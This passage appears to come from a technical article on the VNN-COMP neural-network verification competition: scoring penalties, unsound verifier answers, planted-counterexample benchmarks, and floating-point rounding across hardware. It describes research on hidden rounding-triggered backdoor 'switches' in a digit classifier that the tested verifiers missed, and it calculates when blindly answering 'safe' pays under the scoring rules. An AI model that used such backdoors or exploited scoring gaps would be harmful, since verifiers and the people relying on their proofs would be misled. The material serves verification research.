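The published ranking still includes the 2,000 points. Each benchmark contributes up to 100 points to the overall score. Marabou came second with 594.1, ahead of PyRAT with 585.5 and NeuralSAT with 547.0. Without the 100 points for the vision transformer benchmark, Marabou would have scored 494.1 and come fourth. According to the report, the organisers might update the benchmark's results in a later version.

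Some of the 200 answers may have been true despite the fault. α,β-CROWN proved 79 of the same instances, and nobody has published counterexamples to the other 121. But Marabou's answers were no evidence either way, as later tests confirmed. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran the 2023 version of Marabou on two other vision transformers, each with ten instances known to be violated. Marabou called nine of the ten safe for one network and all ten for the other. Its developers suspected that the fault came from the interaction with the part of Gurobi that handles products of variables, but the exact cause remained unknown.

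### Logical formulas with known answers

One remedy is to use instances with known answers, like the 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas of the SAT ReLU benchmark. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". A formula is satisfiable if its variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses.

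To turn a formula into a network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can then detect whether the clause above is false:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3\bigr).$$

Each clause has a value of 1 if it is false and 0 if it is true. The first output, $y_1$, is 1 minus the sum of these values, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

The inputs of a network can also take values in between, however, and this would ruin the test. If every variable is 0.5, the expression above becomes $\max(0, -0.5) = 0$, and the same happens for any other clause with three different variables. Even an unsatisfiable formula would appear to have a solution. The network therefore needs a second output that detects such values:

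$$y_2 = \sum_i \bigl[\max(0, x_i) - \max(0, 2x_i - 1)\bigr].$$

Each term is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. An input between 0 and 1 can meet the violation condition, $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$, only if it solves the formula. These equations are one way to build the network, and they match Kaulen and colleagues' description of one hidden unit per clause and two per variable.

The benchmark is most useful on its 50 satisfiable formulas, where a safe answer is known to be wrong even if no tool finds the solution. Replay would already expose a false unsafe answer on the 50 unsatisfiable ones. The benchmark also tests how precisely tools write their counterexamples. Since $y_2$ is never negative, every counterexample has a margin of exactly zero, and a tool that submits 0.999999 instead of 1 fails a check without tolerance.

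The organisers have been slow to use known answers as ground truth. In the 2025 report, Kaulen and colleagues still list this as a possibility for future competitions, and it is not among the three changes that Ladner and colleagues describe for 2026. By then, SobolBox had a separate search mode for benchmarks with binary inputs. In this mode it never returns "safe", because a random search cannot prove that no solution exists.

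SAT ReLU can reveal only some kinds of fault. Its networks have a single hidden layer and no operation more complicated than a ReLU, so they would not have exposed Marabou's problem with vision transformers.

### Planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues designed SoundnessBench to cover a wider range of networks. They trained 26 small ones across nine architectures, including fully connected and convolutional networks and vision transformers. The inputs are random numbers instead of real images, and each network sorts them into two classes.

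For each network, they started with ten instances in which they wanted a counterexample and ten without one. The ordinary instances are there so that developers can't simply assume that every safe answer is wrong. To plant a counterexample, the researchers picked a random point near a corner of the input box, where every input had moved by at least 98% of the permitted amount. They then trained the network with two competing goals:

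- It should misclassify the planted point, but only barely. The training stopped pushing once the wrong class led by 0.01, because a larger lead made the point easier for attacks to find.
- It should classify everything else in the box correctly. For this, the researchers repeatedly attacked the network and trained it on the inputs they found, keeping those from the last 300 rounds so that it would not forget earlier ones.

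Finally, they attacked each network much harder, with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each, and with a second collection of attacks. They kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that survived these attacks. In the two networks they examined more closely, these counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs the network classified correctly.

They then ran four tools with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. Three of them gave false safe answers:

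| Network | Planted instances | False safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, smaller box | 1 | α,β-CROWN 1, NeuralSAT 1 |
| Average pooling, larger box | 9 | α,β-CROWN 6 or 9, NeuralSAT 3 or 9, depending on settings |
| Tanh activation | 10 | Marabou (2023 version) 10 |
| First vision transformer | 10 | Marabou (2023 version) 9 |
| Second vision transformer | 10 | Marabou (2023 version) 10 |

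PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, but neither could handle the vision transformers. No tool gave a false "safe" answer on the fully connected networks or the plain convolutional ones with ReLUs.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both used a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. Average pooling replaces each small window of an image with its mean and then moves the window along. The library assumed that the window always moved by its own width. If it moved by less, the library silently computed wrong bounds. Its developers fixed the fault after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases, and both tools adopted the fix. In a vote, these two tools would have backed each other up.

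Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. Three of the average-pooling networks had planted counterexamples, but the faulty library produced false safe answers on only two of them. On the third, which had ten planted instances, the tools failed to prove anything. Wrong bounds lead to a false safe answer only when they are tight enough to complete a proof.

ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that entered in 2026, includes a check that can find wrong bounds without a rival tool or a planted counterexample. It runs the network on sample inputs and compares the values inside the network with the bounds ACT has computed. In the small network, if a tool computes an upper bound of 0.4 for $h$ but the allowed input (0.9, 0.8) gives 0.7, the bound is wrong, whether or not that input violates the property. Sampling can miss a bound that is wrong only in a small part of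 the box.

SoundnessBench has been a scored VNN-COMP benchmark since 2025. Kaulen and colleagues announced in that year's report that every instance had a counterexample, so a developer could avoid penalties for false safe answers by never answering safe on this benchmark. The mixed instances in the 2026 version make this strategy less attractive. Under the general rule, however, a false safe answer is still penalised only if some tool finds a counterexample, and the planted ones are designed to be hard to find. The organisers would have to replay the planted inputs themselves to penalise such answers reliably.

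## What a wrong answer costs

Since 2023, a correct answer has earned 10 points and an incorrect one has incurred a 150-point penalty, so one error cancels fifteen correct answers. The organisers then convert the points on each benchmark into a score between 0 and 100. The same penalty can reduce that score to 0, barely change it or leave it unchanged, so the effect of an error on the final ranking varies widely.

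### Points per instance

| Year | Correct safe answer | Correct unsafe answer | Unknown or timeout | Incorrect answer | Time bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | 10, or 1 if the violation was easy to find | 0 | −100 | 2 for the fastest tool, 1 for the second |
| 2022 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −100 | 2 for the fastest tool, 1 for the second |
| 2023 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −150 | none |
| 2024 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −150 | none |
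| 2025 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −150 | none |

Müller and colleagues kept the penalty at 100 points for 2022, and Brix and colleagues raised it to 150 for 2023. The 2025 rules, reported by Kaulen and colleagues, also set it at 150.

In 2021, an unsafe answer earned only 1 point if random tests or a simple attack had also found a counterexample, which was common. On ACAS Xu, an entry called randgen, apparently a random search that the organisers ran for comparison, found 28 of the 47 known violations and earned 28 points for them.

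The penalty did not shrink when the reward did, as Bak and colleagues' results for NV.jl show. On ACAS Xu, NV.jl had 45 correct safe answers, 9 correct unsafe answers and 5 mismatches, and it finished with −23 points. The mismatches lost it 500 points, so the 54 correct answers must have earned 477. The safe answers account for 450 of these, leaving 27 for the nine violations, which fits two hard ones at 10 points and seven easy ones at 1. If every violation had earned 10 points, as in 2022, NV.jl would have finished with +40.

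The time bonus went to the fastest two tools on each instance. On one ACAS Xu instance, nnenum took 6.4 seconds and got 12 points, Venus took 10.5 seconds and got 11, and three slower tools got 10 each. The organisers counted any time below one second as one second and treated differences of up to 0.2 seconds as ties, so several tools could get the full bonus on an easy instance. In 2022, α,β-CROWN got the full bonus on all 296 instances of a reinforcement-learning benchmark, which gave it 3,552 points instead of 2,960. The organisers dropped the bonus in 2023, and speed has since mattered only for staying within the time limit.

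### When answering beats abstaining

Suppose a tool has an answer that is correct with probability $p$, and an error costs $L$ points. Answering is better on average than returning "unknown" if

$$10p - L(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{L}{L+10}.$$

With $L = 100$, the tool should be more than 90.9% sure of its answer, and with $L = 150$, more than 93.75%. In 2021, an easy violation earned only 1 point, so the tool needed to be 99.0% sure.

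On some benchmarks, the share of safe instances falls between the break-even rates of 90.9% and 93.75%. In 2024, α,β-CROWN solved 98 instances of the Metaroom benchmark and found 91 safe and 7 unsafe. A program that always answered "safe" on these 98 would be right 92.9% of the time. It would score 910 − 700 = 210 points under the 2022 penalty and 910 − 1,050 = −140 under the present one.

This calculation assumes that the organisers catch every error. They catch a false safe answer only if another tool submits a valid counterexample. Let $q$ be the probability that the property is violated, and $d$ the probability that another tool then finds a valid counterexample. The average gain from answering "safe" is

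$$10(1 - qd) - 150\,qd = 10 - 160\,qd,$$

which is positive if $qd$ is below 1/16. If the other tools find every counterexample, the threshold is 93.75% as before. If they find half of them, it pays to answer "safe" with a confidence of 87.5%, and if they find only one in ten, 37.5% is enough. The penalty is therefore weakest on instances whose counterexamples are hard to find.

Before submitting an unsafe answer, the tool can replay its counterexample, which usually brings $p$ close to 0 or 1. If the counterexample is borderline, however, a replay on the tool's own machine doesn't guarantee the same result on the organisers' machine. The tool should then submit it only if the chance of passing exceeds 93.75%, and otherwise keep searching or answer "unknown".

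### From points to a benchmark score

Let $P$ be a tool's points on a benchmark and $M$ the highest number of points that any tool has there. The benchmark score is

$$S = 100 \cdot \frac{\max(0, P)}{M},$$

and the final score is the sum over all benchmarks. The written rules contain only the fraction $P/M$, but the organisers enter 0% in the results tables wherever $P$ is negative.

Dividing by $M$ gives a benchmark with 18 instances the same weight as one with 1,080. It also makes a penalty lower the final score much more on a small benchmark. Each penalty subtracts $100 \cdot 150/M$ points from the final score, as long as the tool's score stays above zero and some other tool leads.

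nnenum got two penalties in 2024, one on a large benchmark and one on a small one. On safeNLP, where $M$ was 10,800, the penalty lowered its score from 89.2 to 87.8. On LinearizeNN, a benchmark with 60 instances and an $M$ of 600, it lowered the score from 98.3 to 73.3. The second error cost eighteen times as much as the first, although the organisers deducted 150 points for each.

α,β-CROWN had a similar experience in 2023. On ACAS Xu it solved 185 of the 186 instances and got a penalty on the last one, which left it with 1,850 − 150 = 1,700 points. nnenum had 1,860, so α,β-CROWN's score was 91.4 instead of 99.5, and it dropped from second place on the benchmark to fifth. It still won the competition by more than 300 points.

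The organisers ran an older set of VGGNet16 instances that year without scoring it. α,β-CROWN proved 14 instances safe, while nnenum, the next best tool, solved 12. The 14 proofs earned α,β-CROWN 140 points, but one 150-point penalty left it at −10 and moved it from first place to last.

An error by the strongest tool also raises its rivals' scores, because it lowers $M$. On another unscored benchmark in 2023, which used handwritten-digit classifiers, α,β-CROWN solved 84 instances but received two penalties and ended with 540 points. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, led with 640 points and a score of 100. Without the two penalties, α,β-CROWN would have set $M$ at 840, and NeuralSAT's score would have been 76.2.

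### Errors below zero

Once a tool's total on a benchmark is negative, further errors there have no effect on the ranking. The last column of this table gives the score that each tool would have had if it had answered "unknown" instead of making its errors:

| Year | Tool and benchmark | Correct | Incorrect | Points | Score | Score without the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Marabou, Verivital | 34 | 26 | 340 − 2,600 = −2,260 | 0 | 48.3 |
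| 2021 | NV.jl, ACAS Xu | 54 | 5 | 477 − 500 = −23 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 2023 | NNV, Collins RUL (aircraft parts) | 23 | 27 | 230 − 4,050 = −3,820 | 0 | 37.1 |
| 2024 | Marabou, safeNLP | 675 | 402 | 6,750 − 60,300 = −53,550 | 0 | 62.5 |

NNV lost its 37.1 points to its first two penalties, so the other 25 did not change its score. On safeNLP, 45 penalties were enough to cancel all of Marabou's points, and the remaining 357 had no effect.

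The floor at zero also undermines the break-even calculation. A tool that cannot solve any instance of a benchmark gets 0 points by abstaining, and it cannot get less by always answering "safe". On LinearizeNN, where 59 of the 60 instances were safe, this would have earned 590 − 150 = 440 points and a score of 73.3, the same as nnenum, which does analyse the networks.

CGDTest benefited most clearly from the floor in 2022. Müller and colleagues note that it often wrongly answered "safe" when other tools found a violation. On the scored benchmarks it had 405 correct answers and 41 incorrect ones. That is 90.8% correct, just under the break-even point of 90.9%, so without time bonuses its answers would have added up to slightly less than zero points. It still came fifth of eleven tools, with 408.4 points, because 28 of its 41 errors fell on four benchmarks where its total was negative, which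 the floor raised to zero. If the organisers had counted the negative percentages, CGDTest would have lost about 559 points on those four benchmarks and come last with about −151.

However, abolishing the floor would create a worse problem. In 2024, a misformatted output left NeuralSAT with −19,870 points on a benchmark where the best tool had 1,580. Without the floor, NeuralSAT would have scored about −1,258 there, while a perfect result on all twelve benchmarks of the regular track was worth 1,200.

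### What "incorrect" covers

The organisers publish the number of penalties for each tool. On the scored benchmarks (for 2024, those of the regular track) the counts were:

| Year | Penalties |
|---|---|
| 2022 | CGDTest 41, VeraPak 5, Marabou 1, α,β-CROWN 1 |
| 2023 | NeuralSAT 35, NNV 35, α,β-CROWN 1 |
| 2024 | Marabou 403, NeuralSAT 281, CORA 101, nnenum 2 |

A tool can be penalised for a correct answer, so these numbers don't measure unsoundness. α,β-CROWN's penalty in 2022 was for correctly reporting a violation on the Collins RUL benchmark. CGDTest answered "safe" on the same instance, and the competition version of α,β-CROWN's code had not saved the counterexample to disk. The team supplied one after the scoring, but the organisers let the penalty stand, which lowered α,β-CROWN's score on the benchmark from 97.9 to 84.2.

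The same kind of fault lost tools many more points in 2024. NeuralSAT and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, wrote their results in a slightly different format from the one in the rules. Brix and colleagues explain that the scoring script penalised them for this although their answers were correct. NeuralSAT had 489 correct safe answers in the regular track, but none of its unsafe answers counted, and 281 penalties brought its scores on all eight of its benchmarks to zero or below. It came last with 0 points. In an appendix with corrected results, it comes second with 1,113.1 points, and CORA's score rises from 251.7 to 439.5.

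The correction for NeuralSAT must have involved more than the 281 penalties. Eight benchmarks can yield at most 800 points, and if every penalised answer had counted as correct, NeuralSAT would have scored about 725. The rest presumably comes from benchmarks that were missing from its original results.

Neither team noticed the problem in time, because the answers looked right when they submitted their tools and the organisers ran the scoring script only later. The organisers planned to describe the format in more detail, run the scoring at submission, and give 0 points for a result that the script cannot read. They say the last change has drawbacks but don't name them. One difficulty is that a script can detect a missing bracket but not every formatting error. It can still read a file that lists the inputs in the wrong order, so the tool would still lose 150 points for that error.

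NeuralSAT's 35 penalties in 2023 had a different cause, but the report is inconsistent about where they occurred. In a footnote, Brix and colleagues attribute all of them to incorrectly parsed constraints in the NN4Sys benchmark. Their benchmark tables show no NeuralSAT penalties on NN4Sys and 35 on a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers. The tables add up to the published total, so the footnote probably names the wrong benchmark. Parsing errors may still be the cause, since a tool that misreads a property can reason correctly and still return a wrong answer.

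If the tables are right, these penalties did not lower NeuralSAT's score, because it had no correct answers on the traffic signs and would have scored 0 there anyway. Thirty-five correct answers would have earned it 83.3 points, enough to move it from fourth place to second.

Marabou's 402 penalties on safeNLP are harder to explain because the 2024 report does not give a cause, but the published counts narrow down the possibilities. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances, 421 as safe and 659 as unsafe. Marabou got credit for 300 safe and 375 unsafe answers. That leaves 121 safe and 284 unsafe instances, and Marabou got a penalty on all but three of them. At least 118 of its penalties must have been on instances that α,β-CROWN had proved safe. A safe answer would have been correct there, so Marabou must have claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. The other 284 or so penalties could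 be for false safe answers, or for real violations reported with a bad counterexample file.

The difference matters to someone choosing a verifier, because a false safe answer means that the tool's proofs are unreliable, whereas a bad counterexample file may come from a bug in a few lines of output code. The counts also leave out unsound proofs that no other tool refuted, such as Marabou's on the vision transformers.

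## Why a counterexample can hold on one machine and fail on another

In 2025 some counterexamples violated the property when a tool found them but not when the organisers replayed them. Kaulen and colleagues attribute this to floating-point rounding on different hardware, a problem they had not discovered in earlier competitions. The input and the network file were the same both times, but the file does not specify the order in which a computer adds numbers, and that order affects the rounding. A single layer of an image classifier can need a million multiplications, and the computer rounds as it adds up the results.

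### Spacing and order

Float32 numbers lie further apart the larger they are. Between $2^k$ and $2^{k+1}$, the gap from one to the next is $2^{k-23}$:

| Number near | Gap to the next float32 number |
|---|---|
| 1 | $2^{-23} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 10 | $2^{-20} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 100 | $2^{-17} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-6}$ |

A tolerance of $10^{-6}$ therefore covers eight such steps for an output near 1, one step near 10, and not even one near 100.

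From $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) upwards the gap is 2, so float32 has no odd numbers there. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this to make a sum go wrong:

$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} \;\to\; 2^{24} - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1.$$

In the first calculation, the exact intermediate result, 16,777,217, lies halfway between two float32 numbers. The standard rounding rule picks the one whose last bit is 0, which is 16,777,216, so the 1 is lost and the final result is 0. Subtracting first avoids this rounding and gives 1. If a violation condition required the result to be at least 1, the same input would be a counterexample only when the subtraction came first. In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1.

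The same problem occurs on a smaller scale with ordinary numbers. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) add $\sqrt{2}$, $e$ and $\pi$ in two different orders in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, and the results first differ in the sixteenth digit.

The small network adds three numbers in its hidden unit, $X_0$, $X_1$ and −1, and that is enough to change a verdict. Take $X_0 = 0.75$ and $X_1 = 0.75 - 2^{-24}$, the input on which 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic disagreed earlier. Two programs that both use float32 can disagree about it too, if one adds the −1 last and the other starts with it:

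| | $(X_0 + X_1) - 1$ | $(-1 + X_0) + X_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| After the first addition | 1.5 (rounded up) | −0.25 |
| $h$ | 0.5 | 0.49999994 |
| $Y_0$ | 0.5 | 0.50000006 |
| $Y_1$ | 0.5 | 0.49999994 |
| Margin | 0 | $-1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Verdict without tolerance | counterexample | no counterexample |

The second program happens to match exact arithmetic here, but both implement the file correctly. If each program always added the terms in its own fixed order, its result would be repeatable, but the two programs could still disagree. *CertiSum* (2026), a paper on training networks with identical results on every platform, explains that the order of addition doesn't affect the result if a program rounds only the final sum. Most programs also round intermediate sums, so their results can depend on the order.

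### Vector instructions, cores and fused operations

Processors change the order of a sum to save time. Vector (SIMD) instructions add several pairs of numbers at once. A processor whose registers hold two numbers computes $x_0 + x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ as $(x_0 + x_2) + (x_1 + x_3)$. For the terms $2^{24}$, 1, $-2^{24}$ and 1, adding from left to right in float32 gives 1, while the vector version gives the correct answer, 2. A 256-bit register holds eight float32 numbers and a 512-bit register holds sixteen, so each width groups the terms differently.

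Schlögl and colleagues ran one image classifier on nine families of Intel and AMD processors, with two cores each, and got five different outputs. The outputs of the Intel families grouped according to the vector instructions they support. With four or eight cores there were four different outputs, and with 16 or 32 cores there were three. They suggest that with more cores, each core's share of the work becomes too small to fill the wide registers, so newer processors use the narrower instructions of older ones.

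So the number of cores can matter as well as the processor model. The machine types VNN-COMP offered in 2025 and 2026 had 8, 32 or 64 virtual processors. However, the experiment used TensorFlow, and onnxruntime may divide the work differently.

Some processors also combine a multiplication and an addition into a fused multiply-add, which rounds once instead of twice. Let $a = 1 + 2^{-12}$ and compute $a \cdot a - (1 + 2^{-11})$. The exact product is $1 + 2^{-11} + 2^{-24}$. A processor that rounds the product to float32 loses the last term and returns 0. A processor that uses a fused multiply-add keeps the term and returns $2^{-24}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. A condition that this output be at most 0 would hold on the first processor and fail on the second.

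### Graphics processors

On a GPU, even the method of calculation can change. A convolution layer slides a small filter across an image. Software can compute this as one large matrix multiplication, or it can first transform the image and filter to reduce the number of multiplications. The methods agree in exact arithmetic but round at different points. Just before the first run, TensorFlow times each method once on random data and uses the fastest. Other activity on the machine can change which method that is. Schlögl and colleagues ran the same model on the same image 33 times on one Nvidia P100. Across those runs, the layers used six different combinations of methods and the model produced four different outputs.

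Parallel addition can also make results vary. In some GPU programs, each thread adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. According to *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), this is equivalent to shuffling the terms at random before adding them. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), only programs of this kind have a random order of addition, while in others the software and the shape of the input completely determine the order.

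The shape includes the number of inputs in a batch, so a verifier that attacks thousands of inputs at once may compute a slightly different output for one of them than onnxruntime does when it replays that input alone.

Many Nvidia chips also have tensor cores, units for matrix multiplication that typically multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products in 32 bits. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) models three generations of them. One of the competition's machine types has a V100, which belongs to the Volta generation. A Volta tensor core lines up a small group of terms with the largest one and adds them together, without the adjustment that ordinary addition makes after each step. The order of terms within the group doesn't affect the result, but the result can differ from a CPU's because a CPU rounds after every addition.

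Rounding the inputs to 16 bits causes larger errors than the additions do. Near 0.75, the ordinary 16-bit format has steps of about 0.0005, so the small network's input (0.7498, 0.7499) rounds to (0.75, 0.75), which gives a tie. The original input's true margin is −0.0006. A tool that searched in this mode would report a counterexample that misses by thousands of float32 steps, and it would need to recompute the output in float32 to detect the error.

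### Rewriting the network before running it

Onnxruntime does not necessarily carry out the operations in the file one by one. It can first optimise the graph, the network's plan of operations. A typical optimisation merges a layer $wx + b$ with a later scaling by $s$:

$$s(wx + b) = (sw)x + sb.$$

The two sides are equal for real numbers, but the right side rounds $sw$ and $sb$ in advance. With graph optimisation on, onnxruntime also divides a network into parts that the GPU software supports, as described in *Jetson-ORB-SLAM3* (2026), a paper on robot navigation. If that software is Nvidia's TensorRT, it compiles each part separately for the chip, so the resulting plan can depend on the hardware.

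*Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) reports an unusually large accuracy gap between two runtimes on the same device. The image classifier ResNet-152 labeled 76.6% of images correctly under TensorRT and 72.0% under onnxruntime. The paper attributes the gap to precision handling, graph transformation and the order of addition. The order of addition is unlikely to explain much of it, because Schlögl and colleagues found that deviations as small as those it causes rarely change labels on natural images.

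Ladner and colleagues report that the proposers of the Relusplitter benchmark turn existing networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify. The two versions are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them give different results for an input very close to the boundary.

### More bits and fewer digits

Moving from 32 to 64 bits makes each rounding error about 500 million times smaller, but the order of addition still affects the result. Schlögl and colleagues ran a 32-bit classifier and a copy converted to 64 bits on fourteen CPU configurations. The 32-bit version gave nine different outputs, and the 64-bit version gave four. A copy converted to 16 bits gave only three because coarse rounding hides small differences, but there seemed to be no pattern in which processors agreed.

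A tool can also get a different result from the checker because it computes with more precision. For the input in the table above, a 64-bit tool correctly finds no violation, while a float32 replay that adds from left to right finds one.

Printing too few digits can lose a counterexample, as the small network showed. Manino and colleagues give an example in which the two inputs are only three float32 steps apart. The SoftSign function, $x/(|x|+1)$, never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in float32 it gives 0.9375 for $x = 15$ and 0.93749994 for $x = 15.00000286$. Adding 1 to the larger input gives a number just above 16, where the gap between float32 numbers doubles, and the denominator rounds up too far. If a tool printed the two inputs with seven significant digits, both would appear as 15.00000 and the violation would disappear.

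### How large the differences are

In the broadest comparison, Schlögl and colleagues ran the same models on the same inputs on 75 platforms, some in commercial clouds and some their own, all with the same version of TensorFlow. One model produced 26 different outputs. The 64 CPU platforms gave between 3 and 16 different outputs per model, and each CPU gave the same result on every run. The 11 GPU platforms gave between 8 and 10, and 39 of 99 GPU results varied from run to run.

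Most of these differences are tiny. In one of the researchers' examples, the network classifies an image as a shirt with a confidence of 0.98742348 on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD processor. For another image, which they found by searching near the decision boundary, the network's output is "shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011 on the Intel processors and "coat" with a confidence of 0.49999996 on the AMD processor.

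A test of onnxruntime itself is more reassuring. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) compared four small ARM computers on 1,000 images. With onnxruntime's standard CPU code, every output was identical to the last bit across three processor designs and versions 1.21 and 1.26 of the library. Switching one computer to the XNNPACK routines changed all 1,000 float32 outputs but none of the labels. On average, the first 15 of the 23 stored bits still agreed, a relative difference of at most about $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

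This was one small network on ARM chips. The disagreements that Kaulen and colleagues found show that the same stability is not guaranteed in the competition.

Counting matching bits can exaggerate the difference between two numbers. 1.5 and 1.4999999 are adjacent float32 values, but all 23 of their fraction bits differ. Schlögl and colleagues found fewer matching bits as they enlarged a single convolution from a thousand to a hundred million multiplications, until none matched. They conclude that at least one value had changed by a factor of two, but the count alone does not show this.

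Worst-case formulas also overestimate rounding differences. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured the rounding differences of individual operations in four models on four types of Nvidia GPU. For the language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

Studies of this kind can also miss differences that matter in VNN-COMP. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares AI chips from different makers and treats two outputs as equal if they differ by no more than $5 \times 10^{-4}$ plus a ten-thousandth of their size. That tolerance suits a search for faulty chips or software, but it can hide a difference large enough to reverse the result in the earlier made-up aircraft example, where the margin between scores was only 0.0001.

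### Why reported inputs lie near the boundary

Rounding can change a verdict only if the margin by which the counterexample violates the property is about as small as the difference between the two runs' outputs. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes the same point about medical images, where numerical differences matter only when they change the model's top answer.

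Several common methods of finding counterexamples lead tools to the boundary, where a small difference between machines can decide whether a counterexample holds. By chance alone, such disagreements should almost never happen in the competition. If the margins of counterexamples were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a difference of $10^{-6}$ between machines would affect about one in a million, and α,β-CROWN, which found the most violations in the regular track in 2025, found only 1,082.

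Solvers for linear problems are one cause. NeuralSAT uses Gurobi, nnenum uses GLPK and n2v uses HiGHS. A linear problem describes a region with flat sides, and the simplex method, the most common way to solve one, moves from corner to corner of that region. In the small network, with both inputs running from 0 to 1, the counterexamples form a triangle with corners (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (1, 1). The outputs tie exactly at the first two corners and differ by 1 at the last. A solver that only has to find some point in the triangle may return any of these corners. With a tolerance like Gurobi's, the point may lie slightly outside the triangle.

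Attacks that stop at their first success also leave small margins, though how small depends heavily on the step size. Suppose an attack on the small network raises each input by 0.001 per step. Each step then raises the margin by 0.004, so the first success has a margin between 0 and 0.004. Only about one in 4,000 such margins would be below $10^{-6}$. A method that searches for the decision boundary gets much closer to it. SobolBox, for example, uses Sign-OPT, an attack that looks for the nearest point where the network's decision changes.

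For some properties, such as those in the SAT ReLU benchmark, every solution meets a threshold exactly, so a tool can't choose one with a margin. These solutions can still give the same result on every machine. The inputs of a SAT ReLU solution are all 0 or 1, and if the weights are small whole numbers, as in the construction shown earlier, so are all the intermediate results. Float32 stores these numbers without rounding, so the order of operations doesn't change the result, as long as the tool submits exact zeros and ones.

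Researchers can also search for inputs that the same model classifies differently on two machines. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) did this for the mathematical libraries of Intel, Nvidia and Apple in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute of one of these researchers, gives the example of an image that a model might classify as a cat with Intel's library and as a dog with Nvidia's. Verifiers in the competition have no reason to look for such inputs, but one that searches near the decision boundary may find them by accident.

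### The network on paper and the network that runs

Szász and colleagues distinguish the theoretical network, a function on real numbers, from the deployed network, which is whatever a particular combination of hardware, software and number format computes. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact output, but practically sound only if they contain every output the deployed network can produce.

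A verifier that is sound in theory can be unsound in practice, because the order of additions can change a floating-point result. For example, adding $1 + 1 + 2^{24} - 2^{24}$ from left to right in float32 causes no rounding error, so a verifier that uses this order correctly computes 2 as both the lower and upper bound. A machine that starts with $2^{24}$ loses both ones to rounding and gets 0, which is outside those bounds. Szász and colleagues prove that, for any fixed rounding rule, bounds computed in one order may not contain the result computed in another. The bounds are safe if the verifier uses exactly the same order as the machine.

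They also turned such sums into hidden switches in a classifier of handwritten digits. One switch reacts to the number format, and the network's accuracy drops from 98.11% to 0.11% in the format the researchers chose as the trigger. Three more react to the order of addition. The researchers tested these three in every combination of two software libraries, CPU or GPU, and batches of 1 or 10 images. Of the eight settings, the most sensitive switch fired in five, another in one, and the last, which needs a rare order, in none. With the most sensitive switch, the network running in PyTorch on a GPU got almost every digit wrong when given one image at a time but worked normally in batches of ten.

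The researchers then gave these networks to ten verifier configurations, with 100 test images each. The configurations included several versions of β-CROWN, one of the methods behind α,β-CROWN. All ten missed the switch for the number format and the one that needs a rare order. The number-format switch fired in their tests, but the rare-order switch never did, so counting it as a failure is debatable. PyRAT was not tested. Its developers now claim floating-point soundness only for CPU calculations, although it competed on a GPU machine in 2026.

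The argument applies fully to safe answers, which usually rest on an analysis of the theoretical network. A replayed counterexample is better supported because onnxruntime actually runs the network. The replay establishes the output on one deployment only, whatever exact arithmetic would give. In ordinary networks, where the differences are small, a margin of 0.4 is good evidence that the violation will also occur on other machines, but it is no evidence in a network with a hidden switch, whose output may change completely from one machine to another.

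A tool that searches with PyTorch on a GPU is searching a slightly different network from the one onnxruntime runs on a CPU, so it can miss violations in the deployed network or report ones that are not there. Szász and colleagues note that a search for bad inputs can be complete for the deployed network only if it uses the deployed implementation.

A correct proof and a successful replay can contradict each other near the boundary. Suppose the small network's box ends at $X_0 = 0.75$ and $X_1 = 0.75 - 2^{-24}$. The inputs then add up to less than 1.5, so the property holds for all real numbers in the box, and a tool that proves this is correct. If onnxruntime adds from left to right, replaying the corner of the box gives a tie, which counts as a valid counterexample even without any tolerance, and the tool with the correct proof would get the 150-point penalty.

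Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that using a fixed version of onnxruntime makes the verdict reproducible within the competition, but that the verdict still depends on the implementation.

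## The 2025 results under two tolerances and the rules for 2026

The organisers presented the 2025 results in Zagreb in July. While preparing the report, they found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. In November, Wu told participants that the report would therefore contain two sets of results. The finished report is dated 22 December on that year's VNN-COMP page.

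The two sets of results use the same answers from the same tools but differ in how the checker tests counterexamples. In the zero-tolerance set, the replay must violate the specification exactly, while in the other set the checker allows a shortfall of up to $10^{-6}$. Kaulen and colleagues base each tool's official rank on the zero-tolerance set and call the other an alternative.

### The two rankings

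Seven tools competed in the regular track:

| Tool | Score at zero tolerance | Score at $10^{-6}$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 (1st) | 1,600.0 (1st) | +33.1 |
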